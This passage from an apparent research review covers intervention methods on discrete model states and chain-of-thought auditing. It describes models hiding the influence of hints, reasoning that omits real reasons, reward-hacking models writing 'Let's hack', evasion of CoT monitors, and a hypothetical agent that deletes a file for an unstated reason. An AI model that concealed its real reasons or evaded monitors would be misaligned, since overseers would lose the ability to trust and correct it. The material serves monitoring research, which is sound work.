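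When told that their reasoning contained one irrelevant extra step, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on general-knowledge questions. They almost never located a paraphrased or missing step. In a related test, detection fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous one. These results suggest that the models notice when a step is irrelevant, rather than recognizing that they didn't write it.

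A model can also resist an edit without reporting it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, chose harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as between independent and blockbuster games. They then inserted reasoning that argued for the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, said that 35% of the inserted reasoning was not its own and never disowned its real reasoning. It moved away from the inserted preference in 49% of cases, including many where it had not identified the text as foreign. The researchers put the inserted text in the visible response because Anthropic's interface did not allow edits to the model's actual reasoning.

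Across eight models, detecting an edit and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Style mismatches mainly affected detection, while preference mismatches mainly affected resistance. Asking a model whether it detected an edit is therefore a poor way to check whether the edit disturbed the experiment. A more informative check would be to insert text that has the same unfamiliar style but supports the model's usual answer, and compare the results.

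### Transplanting reasoning influenced by a hint

A model's reasoning can also reflect information that doesn't appear in it. Macar and colleagues studied this with transplant resampling, which works like activation patching but copies text between runs instead of activations. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points, and for each one chose a reasoning trace that ended in that answer but didn't include the hint.

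They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first i sentences of the trace and sampled 100 continuations. Repeating this for every i shows how much of the hint's influence comes through the text. The hinted answer usually became gradually more frequent as they inserted more sentences, with no jump at any single sentence. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. They describe this as "nudged" reasoning, in which a hint slightly biases many small choices.

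The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any trace that ends in a particular answer should make that answer more likely as the model gets closer to stating it. Du and colleagues found that, without any hint, 59% of the small Qwen3 model's incorrect responses in thinking mode moved gradually toward the wrong answer and 24% moved suddenly. Transplanting traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful control. The reduced use of "Wait" is better evidence because it comes from comparing reasoning with and without the hint.

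The result also depends on removing the hint from the prompt. Du and colleagues kept a similar hint in place on 100 moral questions, and the model's answer matched the hint 95% of the time. Only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without the hint. With the hint still present, the answer is often nearly certain before the reasoning starts, so resampling makes the text look unimportant. A transplant can show that the same kind of text would move a model toward the hinted answer when the hint is not in its prompt.

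The transplanted text comes from a run with a different prompt, so it is close to off-policy, but it still changes answers. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an informal replication, applies the procedure to two smaller models and reports that the effect carries over to other model families. This suggests that other models can pick up the bias from the words themselves.

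Macar and colleagues studied hiring bias with a version of resampling that needs less compute. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence rather than 100 times, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. The statement "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because it distinguished the interview from the final hiring decision. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance by 5.9 points.

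The model tended to write favorable sentences more often for Black women than for White men, matching the direction of the bias in its decisions (r = 0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, the sentences that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions. That analysis did not use resampling, so some sentences may merely accompany a decision the model was already likely to make.

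### Edited reasoning in a robot

An off-policy edit can have a large effect when the model has little chance to correct it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam et al., 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, writes a short chain of reasoning, and produces the next 10 movements. It then receives a new image and writes new reasoning.

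The experiment used 10 tasks set in the same scene, so the image alone does not reveal the goal. The corrupted texts replace each object's name with another, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The table gives the success rate on the original task over 600 attempts per condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
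| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Corrupted | Written from the corrupted instruction | 11.5% |
| Corrupted | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Corrupting only the robot's reasoning lowered its success rate by 20.8 percentage points. When the instruction was corrupted, supplying the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with gains on all 10 tasks, but success remained 38.0 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points, so the reasoning controls less of the robot's behavior than they expected.

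The size of the improvement is uncertain. The new reasoning both removes a false statement and supplies a true one, and separating these effects would require a test with an empty chain. The insertion also accidentally duplicated the markers around the reasoning, which could have changed the success rate. However, the markers contain no information about the correct goal, so they cannot explain why the robot pursued it more often.

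Trinh and colleagues changed the reasoning each time the model wrote it, rather than inserting a single sentence into a long chain of thought, and the model then had to act without writing anything more. In *Thought Branches* and in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, the model could continue reasoning after the edit and return to its earlier conclusion.

The effect also depends on what other information the model can use. Trinh and colleagues corrupted the reasoning in three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal or the instruction only has to identify an object. Success fell by 3.2 to 6.2 percentage points, compared with 19.3 for the original 10 tasks in the same earlier round of tests. The differences between tasks that Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 may have a similar cause, since their model relied most on its written reasoning on tasks it had trouble answering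 without that reasoning.

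## What an intervention on a discrete state should mean

A researcher can delete a sentence from a chain of thought, replace it with one the model might have written, or copy one in from another run. All three edits change the same state, but each is useful for answering a different question. Researchers commonly start with a very small change when an activation is continuous, but a discrete state has no such default because even the smallest change replaces its value with another.

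### The questions that different interventions answer

Suppose a layer selects one of three codes. On inputs of a certain type, it selects A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The model's score is 10 with A or B and 1 with C. On the input under study, the layer selected A. Replacing A with B has no effect, and replacing it with C lowers the score by 9. Drawing the replacement at random, using the layer's usual frequencies, lowers the score by 0.9 on average, or by 3 if the draw excludes A. All four numbers correctly measure how much the selection of A matters.

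| Intervention | Question |
|---|---|
| Insert another valid state | What would the model do with this particular value? |
| Insert the state from a matched input | Does the state carry the information that differs between the inputs? |
| Draw a replacement from the model's own distribution | How much does this value matter compared with what the model usually produces here? |
| Mark the state as missing | Can the model do without the information? |
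| Change the state and hold later selections fixed | What does the state contribute through the parts that originally ran? |
| Change the state and let later selections rerun | What would happen in the deployed model? |
| Change the model or its input and replay the same sampling noise | What would this particular text have been? |

Measures of reasoning steps differ in the same way. The importance score in *Thought Anchors* excludes replacements that resemble the original sentence, while Du and colleagues' advantage includes them. A sentence that the model nearly always writes can therefore have a high importance and an advantage close to zero.

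### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Copying a state between matched inputs can test a specific hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and specifies which parts of the network correspond to each of its variables. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input but sets the chosen part to the value it has on a source input. The researcher then makes the same substitution in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

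The test that swapped blocks of CALR's latent vectors between problems followed this logic. It tested the hypothesis that one block stores the first result of a calculation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of substitutions for which the network and the algorithm agree. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if this accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower.

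That percentage depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher tests. If the base and the source have the same value for the variable, the algorithm predicts no change, and a network that ignores the inserted state would pass. Pairs for which the algorithm predicts a new answer are more informative.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) places activation patching and causal scrubbing in the same family of methods. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis being tested is true, then checks whether the model's behavior stays the same.

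The theory also gives a reason to prefer valid states. Geiger and colleagues allow the map from network states to the algorithm's values to be partial, so some network states may have no corresponding value. The average of two codes may be such a state. If so, the algorithm makes no prediction about it, and the network's behavior in that state is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

An interchange intervention can also show that a discrete description leaves something out. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by calculating

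½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ + x₂].

A network can compute the larger of x₁ and x₂ as ½(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ + x₂). A simplified version replaces the two ReLU terms with one yes-or-no variable, which records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and outputs x₁ for yes and x₂ for no. This version has been presented as an abstraction of the network, and the two agree on every input. They can disagree under intervention, however. If the base input is (5, 3) and the source input is (2, 3), copying the source's ReLU terms into the network gives ½(0 + 1 + 8) = 4.5, while changing the variable from yes to no in the simplified version gives 3. The outputs differ because the ReLU terms record the size of x₁ − x₂ as well as its sign, while the yes-or-no variable records only the sign.

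### Interventions and counterfactuals

Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory because they study deterministic networks. Researchers represent sampled text with a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and random noise. Each new token is a function of the earlier tokens, the language model's weights and the noise in that sampling step.

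*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses this framework to separate interventions from counterfactuals, which interpretability papers often confuse. An intervention changes part of the system and draws new noise, so it shows what would happen in general. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case if part of the system had been different. Computing it requires inferring the noise that produced the original outcome, making the change, and running the system again with the same noise.

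Suppose a model answered incorrectly, and after a researcher removes one sentence from its reasoning, 60 out of 100 rollouts are correct. This measures the effect of an intervention, but it doesn't establish whether the original attempt, with the same random draws, would have been correct without the sentence. The resampling experiments on chains of thought all draw new noise, so their results concern interventions. Greedy decoding has no noise, so rerunning the model without the sentence also shows what the original attempt would have produced.

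### The Gumbel-max construction

To replay the noise, a researcher needs a sampling rule that separates it from the probabilities. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max rule, which adds the same noise gᵥ to the log-probabilities as the Gumbel-Softmax trick but picks the token with the highest total instead of a mixture:

token = argmaxᵥ (log pᵥ + gᵥ).

Suppose A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives totals of −0.31 for A and −0.02 for B, so the rule picks B. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.35, the totals with the same noise are −0.23 and −0.15, and the rule still picks B. At 0.8 and 0.2, they are −0.02 and −0.71, and it picks A. The choice switches when A's probability reaches about 0.67, so replaying the noise gives this choice a definite margin of about 0.07.

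If the researcher knows only that the model chose B, the noise value is uncertain. The model chooses B for 40% of all noise values under the original probabilities and for 35% after the first edit. Every noise value that produces B after the edit also produced B before it, so the model still chooses B with probability 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%. The next table gives the chance of A under each method.

| New probability of A | Fresh sampling | Replay with known noise | Replay with noise inferred from B |
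|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 65% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 50% |

If the model had chosen A originally, replay would always give A again, because both edits make A more likely. This property, called counterfactual stability, means that replay can switch from the chosen token to another only if the other token's probability has risen relative to that of the chosen token.

### Replaying the noise after a token changes

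In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built the Gumbel-max rule into the samplers of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Ministral. Their sampler saves the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes much less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. Restarting from the same seed would not work because the edited input already contains part of the output, so the random draws would no longer line up.

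In one example, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the text diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but the ending changed from the captain losing everyone she loved to a reunion with a lost sailor. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

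The paper concludes that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to minor changes. The method itself probably adds to the divergence between the original and new texts. It replays noise by position, so once the new text gains or loses a word, each later noise value applies to a different point in the sentence and no longer favors the original word.

They also replaced random tokens in answers to 2,000 user questions, twice per answer. The regenerated text was closer to the original with replayed noise than with fresh noise, for both models and at every temperature tested. The same was true when the sampler considered only the most likely tokens, although stability is not guaranteed in that case.

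Another experiment used replay to look for bias. Llama generated census records for 114 fictional people, and the median income was the same for men and women. Chatzi and colleagues then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The share of people whose income stays the same depends on the noise model, because it compares two outcomes for the same person. The average change in income does not, and fresh sampling would give the same average with more random variation.

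### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues apply the method to changes inside the model and to text whose sampling noise was not recorded. For each position, they draw a total score for the token that appears there, then draw scores for all other tokens from the part of the Gumbel distribution below that score. Subtracting the model's logits from these scores leaves noise values that would have produced the text. They then run the edited model with that noise.

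They used this to test whether common edits change only what they are meant to change. One edit used MEMIT, which alters a few weights to replace a fact, such as changing the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. The others were steering toward honesty, steering biographies from male to female, and instruction tuning. The original models continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences. Most of these sentences had nothing to do with the edits, so a precise edit should have left the continuations almost unchanged.

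MEMIT was the most precise, but its counterfactual sentences still differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10% to 15%. Instruction tuning changed a description of conchiolins from small growths on a cactus to proteins in eggshell. Edit distance exaggerates the number of separate side effects, because one changed token early in a sentence can alter everything after it. A random edit of the same size would again be a useful control.

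Ravfogel and colleagues also collected 75 sentences in which the original model placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions named Rome and 45.4% still named Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope. The edit may have worked better than the Paris figure suggests, because replay makes the original token more likely to reappear. Paris therefore appears more often than it would in fresh samples, unless the original model almost always wrote Paris.

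### Why data cannot settle the noise model

Different noise models can match a language model's probabilities exactly and still give opposite counterfactuals. Beckers (2025) proves this with a simple case in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. Suppose a model answers yes to one prompt 30% of the time and to another 50% of the time. The table describes two samplers that produce these rates.

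| Noise values that lead to | Sampler 1 | Sampler 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the first prompt only | 30% | 0% |
| Yes to the second prompt only | 50% | 20% |
| Yes to both | 0% | 30% |
| No to both | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the model received the first prompt and answered yes. Given the second prompt instead, it would certainly have answered no with sampler 1 and yes with sampler 2. Each run shows the answer to only one prompt, so no number of runs can distinguish the samplers.

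Counterfactual stability rules out sampler 1, because "yes" is more likely for the second prompt. It also rules out a common sampling method that divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in a fixed order, in proportion to their probabilities, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the random number is 0.65, which selects B. If the probabilities change to 0.05, 0.55 and 0.4, the same number selects C, even though B's probability has grown by the largest factor. If B came first in the order, any number that selected B before the change would still select it afterward. The counterfactual therefore depends on how the designers numbered the vocabulary. When Chatzi and colleagues tried this sampler, the replayed text was less similar to the original than with Gumbel-max, but more similar than with fresh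 noise.

However, when there are more than two options, other rules besides Gumbel-max also satisfy stability. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice with a 1927 model of human decisions, in which each option has a fixed value plus independent noise and the highest total wins. If the noise has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise reproduces softmax probabilities. They acknowledge that their justification is an appeal to precedent. In Chatzi and colleagues' experiments, the noise model is true by construction because they wrote the sampler. Their results therefore depend partly on that sampler, and another would give different counterfactuals for the same network.

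Beckers argues for dropping the shared noise. If we treat sampling as truly random, the output from one prompt carries no information about what another prompt would have produced, and the correct counterfactual is a fresh sample from the new prompt. This works for any model, including those that researchers can use only through a company's interface. It also helps with explanations that look for a small change in the prompt that leads to a very different output, because replaying the noise biases the result toward the original output and makes such changes harder to find. But assuming that nothing carries over between prompts is also a choice about noise, and researchers cannot confirm it from the model's outputs either.

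Counterfactuals about agents also require an assumption about noise in the environment. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) studies what an agent would have done and reported if the user had worded a request differently. It uses Gumbel-max for the agent's tokens and a separate noise variable for the environment's response, so its results depend on both noise models.

Replay can be useful without any claim about what would really have happened. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rewrite student essays to a different standard while keeping them close to the originals. The method infers noise from the original essay, multiplies it by an adjustable factor β, and adds it to the logits under a prompt for a different score. On one set of essays, this raised similarity to the original from 0.22 to 0.48 but lowered agreement with the requested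 score from 0.61 to 0.40. McNichols and colleagues describe the Gumbel-max rule as a modeling choice, not a discovered structure.

They set β to 0.1 or less. Full replay would probably be too strong. Suppose the model gives a student's word a probability of 0.1%, and the new prompt lowers it to 0.05%. A fresh sample would almost never contain that word, but full replay would keep it about half the time if the other words' relative probabilities stayed the same. The same problem would affect any handwritten text that a researcher inserts into a model's reasoning and treats as if the model had sampled it.

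### Counterfactuals about actions instead of tokens

The preference for the original token causes a different problem when the token's meaning changes. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise from the first scene makes option 2 more likely in the second, even though the agent's earlier choice was cautious.

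Their alternative applies the noise to a category, such as cautious or bold. They infer the noise behind the observed category, use it to find the probability of each category in the new scene, and then choose among the actions that fit. Suppose the agent chooses options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when it faces the bear, and only option 1 is bold. When it faces the lion, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only option 2 is bold. The table gives the results for the lion after the agent hid from the bear, with Gumbel noise applied to either the option numbers or the two categories.

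| Option with the lion | Fresh sampling | Noise on option numbers | Noise on categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cautious | 20% | 0% | 33% |
| 2, bold | 50% | 100% | 17% |
| 3, cautious | 30% | 0% | 50% |

The probability of caution is 0.6 with the bear and 0.5 with the lion, so a cautious choice stays cautious with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83%. The method divides this 83% between options 1 and 3 in proportion to their usual probabilities. It needs only samples from the model, whereas replaying token noise requires the logits. It also works when the two scenes offer different numbers of options, which leaves some options with no noise to replay.

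Pona and colleagues tested their method on 250 biographies from GPT-2 XL, using the same male-to-female steering as Ravfogel and colleagues. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with token-level replay. In a second test, they replaced the last word of a prompt and tracked the emotion of the continuation. With their method, the emotion changed in 2% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 5% for a small Llama model, compared with 32% and 37% with token-level replay.

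These results show that the method preserves the chosen category, as it was designed to, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. If steering a model toward female biographies also changes people's professions, a researcher would want to find that side effect, and a method that holds the profession steady would hide it. Categories are better for questions about an agent's disposition, such as whether it would have been equally cautious elsewhere. The answer then depends on how the categories are defined. When another language model identified them automatically, the small Llama model's category still changed in 41% of cases, compared with 67% for token-level replay.

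### Choosing an intervention for each discrete state

A model computes most discrete states deterministically from its input, so the noise model does not matter for them. The researcher mainly has to choose which replacement to use and what to recompute afterward.

| Discrete state | Suitable intervention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input token | Swap in a word from a matched prompt | The result is a contrast between two words, so it depends on the second word |
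| Attention concentrated on one position | Patch the query or key and recompute the softmax | Patching one score can miss the joint effect of several |
| Expert routing | Replace an expert and let later routers rerun, then repeat with routing fixed | The total effect includes later switches, and the fixed version is not the deployed model |
| Top-k features in an SAE | Change the model's own activation and select the features again | A small change in the activation can look large in the features |
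| Codebook entry | Swap in the code from a matched input, or an "unknown" code if training included one | Some codes never occur at that position |
| Rounded weights | Patch activations from the full-precision model into the quantized one | The patched model is a mixture that nobody uses |
| Rounded activations | Patch single components and groups in the quantized model | Changes smaller than the margin disappear |
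| Sampled token | Force each likely alternative and sample continuations | Precise estimates need many samples |
| Sentence in a chain of thought | Resample from the same prefix and keep replacements with a different meaning | Replacements may be rare, and the model may restore the idea later |
| One particular sampled text | Change the model or prompt and replay the noise | The answer depends on a noise model that data cannot confirm |
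| An agent's action | Replay noise on categories of action | The researcher's categories determine what stays the same |

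## Auditing models that reason in tokens

An auditor who reads a model's chain of thought usually wants to know why the model did something. Suppose an AI agent writes "This log file is a duplicate, so I can delete it" and then deletes the file. The auditor might conclude that the text caused the deletion, that it gives the real reason, or that it leaves out nothing relevant. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

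Suppose the agent deletes the file in 90% of runs. When the auditor replaces the sentence with others that the agent might have written, the rate falls to 40%, so the text does affect the action. The auditor then changes the prompt so that the file is no longer a duplicate. The agent still deletes it in 85% of runs, with a different justification, so duplication was at most a minor reason. When the auditor restores the duplicate but removes a line in the file that records an earlier mistake by the agent, the rate falls to 20%, so the record of the mistake was a major influence that the agent never mentioned.

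| Claim | Test | What remains open if the claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| The text caused the action | Replace part of the reasoning, let the model continue and compare the actions | The effect may not depend on the ordinary meaning of the words |
| The text gives the real reason | Change the stated reason in the prompt and see whether the action changes | There may be other reasons |
| The text leaves out nothing relevant | Change other factors one at a time and check whether the text mentions those that matter | Factors that nobody tested may matter |

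One counterexample refutes the claim that nothing is missing, but passing any number of tests does not prove it. Reading the text is not enough to verify any of the three claims. In Discrete Latent Reasoning, for example, the codes contained the steps of a solution, but the model's answers did not depend on those steps.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers publish results from several such tests, because no single test detects every kind of misleading reasoning. One of these tests is to paraphrase the reasoning, keeping its meaning. If performance drops, the original wording may have carried hidden information. But a drop can have a more ordinary cause, such as the paraphrases leaving out expressions of doubt, as von Recum and colleagues' did.

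### Reasons missing from the text

The usual test for omitted reasons adds a misleading hint to a question and checks whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied this test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that the models often failed to mention the hint, with acknowledgment rates as low as 25%.

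Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer does not |
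|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An auditor who read only the visible answers would find no sign of the hint in 67% of these cases, compared with 12% for an auditor who read the reasoning. In an extreme case, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 visible answers.

The 12% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often models hide an influence. A model can write "professor" without stating that the professor's opinion decided its answer, and words on Young's list such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons. Some models would have given the same wrong answer without the hint. On a four-option question, a model that picks a wrong answer at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time. In a companion study, Young found that changing only the classifier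 could shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. Differences in counting may therefore explain part of the gap between the 25% Young cites from Chen and colleagues and the 88% in this table.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

A model can follow a hint without writing anything, but it may need to write out some of its reasoning on harder tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety organizations, bases this argument on the structure of the transformer. While a transformer processes a token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The key-value cache carries information to later positions, but not back to earlier layers. Only a sampled token can carry information back to those layers, because it enters the model again at the bottom. A calculation with more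 consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the written text.

Korbak and his coauthors conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on difficult enough tasks, and that people can understand this text by default. They distinguish this need from a tendency to write reasoning down, which training could remove. If a task does not require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done the harmful reasoning in its activations. An explicit statement of bad intent is much more informative, such as the "Let's hack" that models have sometimes written before exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

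Even on a hard task, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. Emmons and colleagues (2025) made a stronger case in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They argued that a monitor can detect what matters when the chain of thought is necessary, and that earlier failures came from tasks where the model could find its answer without one and then write a justification. Their experiments supported this, with perfect or nearly perfect detection, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026).

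Bürger and colleagues then found cases where the stronger claim fails. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer immediately. To measure the influence of one fact, they removed it from the prompt and compared the share of correct answers with the fact, p₁, and without it, p₀. If p₁ is larger, the fact influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

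R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

For example, if a model's accuracy is 50% with the patient's age and 40% without it, age influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. If the written reasoning uses age for only 5% of the correct answers, it omits age in at least three quarters of the answers that age influenced.

In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct thyroid diagnoses on average, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never used either fact, even when the chain of thought was necessary. For instance, a model might need to write down a conversion of laboratory values but take the patient's sex into account only when it gives the answer.

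A further test suggests that this is not the main explanation. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without one of the facts and inserted the fact at the point where the answer had settled, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, even though it didn't mention the fact. This resembles the "nudged" reasoning in *Thought Branches*, where a hint slightly changed many choices in the reasoning.

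The results do not contradict the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which probably required several consecutive steps of reasoning about what the monitor was meant to detect. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work in that situation, as long as training does not push the model to hide its reasoning. They tested only harmless tasks and models with up to 31 billion parameters. Their score also does not penalize false mentions, so a model that listed every fact as important would score perfectly.

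Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and could complete many more tasks with no chain of thought. It was also much better than earlier OpenAI models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. After accounting for length, Argon was no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's ability to control its reasoning does not show that it uses that ability to deceive anyone. But the argument from necessity now covers fewer tasks, so an auditor has to check whether the model under test can do the task without writing.

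*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a check that takes less computation, in which a language model rates existing reasoning for legibility and coverage. Coverage measures whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The reasoning given for a diagnosis can score well on coverage and still omit the influence of the patient's sex, because a complete argument for an answer need not include everything that led the model to it. According to the paper, the scores also do not account for strategic behavior.

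### How many rollouts an audit needs

Most of these tests compare the rate of some behavior in two arms, such as rollouts with and without a sentence. With n rollouts per arm and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

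n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

rollouts in each arm.

| Rollouts per arm | 95% interval on the difference | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 points | 20 points |
| 400 | ±7 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,570 | ±3.5 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | 2 points |

The usual 100 rollouts are enough to find a sentence that redirects the whole answer, but they would detect a real 5-point effect only about 11% of the time.

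The total number of rollouts grows with the length of the reasoning. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 150 sentences requires 15,000 continuations, even if the rollouts that start after one sentence are reused as the comparison for the next. At 1,570 per sentence, it requires about 236,000. Testing 150 sentences at the 5% level would also produce seven or eight false alarms on average if no sentence had any effect. Dividing the significance level by 150 to correct for this raises the number of rollouts needed to detect a 5-point effect to about 3,900 per arm.

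Screening every sentence with 100 rollouts and then retesting the few with the largest apparent effects with many more takes less compute. The retest needs fresh samples because sentences that look important in the screen do so partly by chance, which makes their first estimates too high on average. Bürger and colleagues avoided this bias by using one batch of 1,000 rollouts to select influential facts and another to measure their effects. They kept only facts that appeared to raise accuracy by more than 8 points. With 100 rollouts per arm, a fact with no effect could pass that threshold up to 14% of the time, compared with about 0.02% with 1,000. Their experiments took about 5,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

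Rare behavior is a different problem because ruling it out takes many runs. If an agent does nothing harmful in 100 runs, its rate of harmful behavior could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without an incident. The runs also have to cover different situations, because 3,000 samples from one prompt limit the rate only for that prompt.

Sampling more rollouts does not show whether a factor influenced one particular response, and the result of replaying the random noise depends on the assumed noise model. Bürger and colleagues therefore make claims only about the distribution of responses. An auditor investigating a single incident can show that a factor makes such incidents more likely, which is weaker than showing that it caused this one.

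### The access each test needs

Auditors can run some of these tests through an ordinary interface, but others require information that companies usually keep private.

| Access | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sampling answers | Change a factor in the prompt and measure whether the action changes |
| Reading the hidden reasoning | Check whether the reasoning mentions that factor |
| Supplying partial reasoning for the model to continue | Shorten, paraphrase or resample the reasoning, or force an immediate answer |
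| Reading and changing activations | Look for information that is missing from the text and test whether it affects the action |
| Running the weights at the deployed precision | Check that a finding applies to the version people use |

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had permission to read Claude's reasoning but not to edit it. An auditor in that position can look for reasons the model omitted but cannot directly test whether the reasoning caused the action.

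Activations are most useful for finding factors to test. For example, a probe might show that the agent's activations represent the earlier mistake in the log file, even though the agent's text does not mention that mistake. The auditor could then patch the activation or remove the record from the prompt to test whether the mistake influenced the deletion.

Davies and Bearman also recommend giving qualified outsiders details of the model's architecture. The argument from necessity holds only if written tokens are the only way information returns to the lower layers, which is not true of some designs. Journalists have reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped transformer", which can do more reasoning before it writes a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

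### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Access to hidden reasoning has some precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

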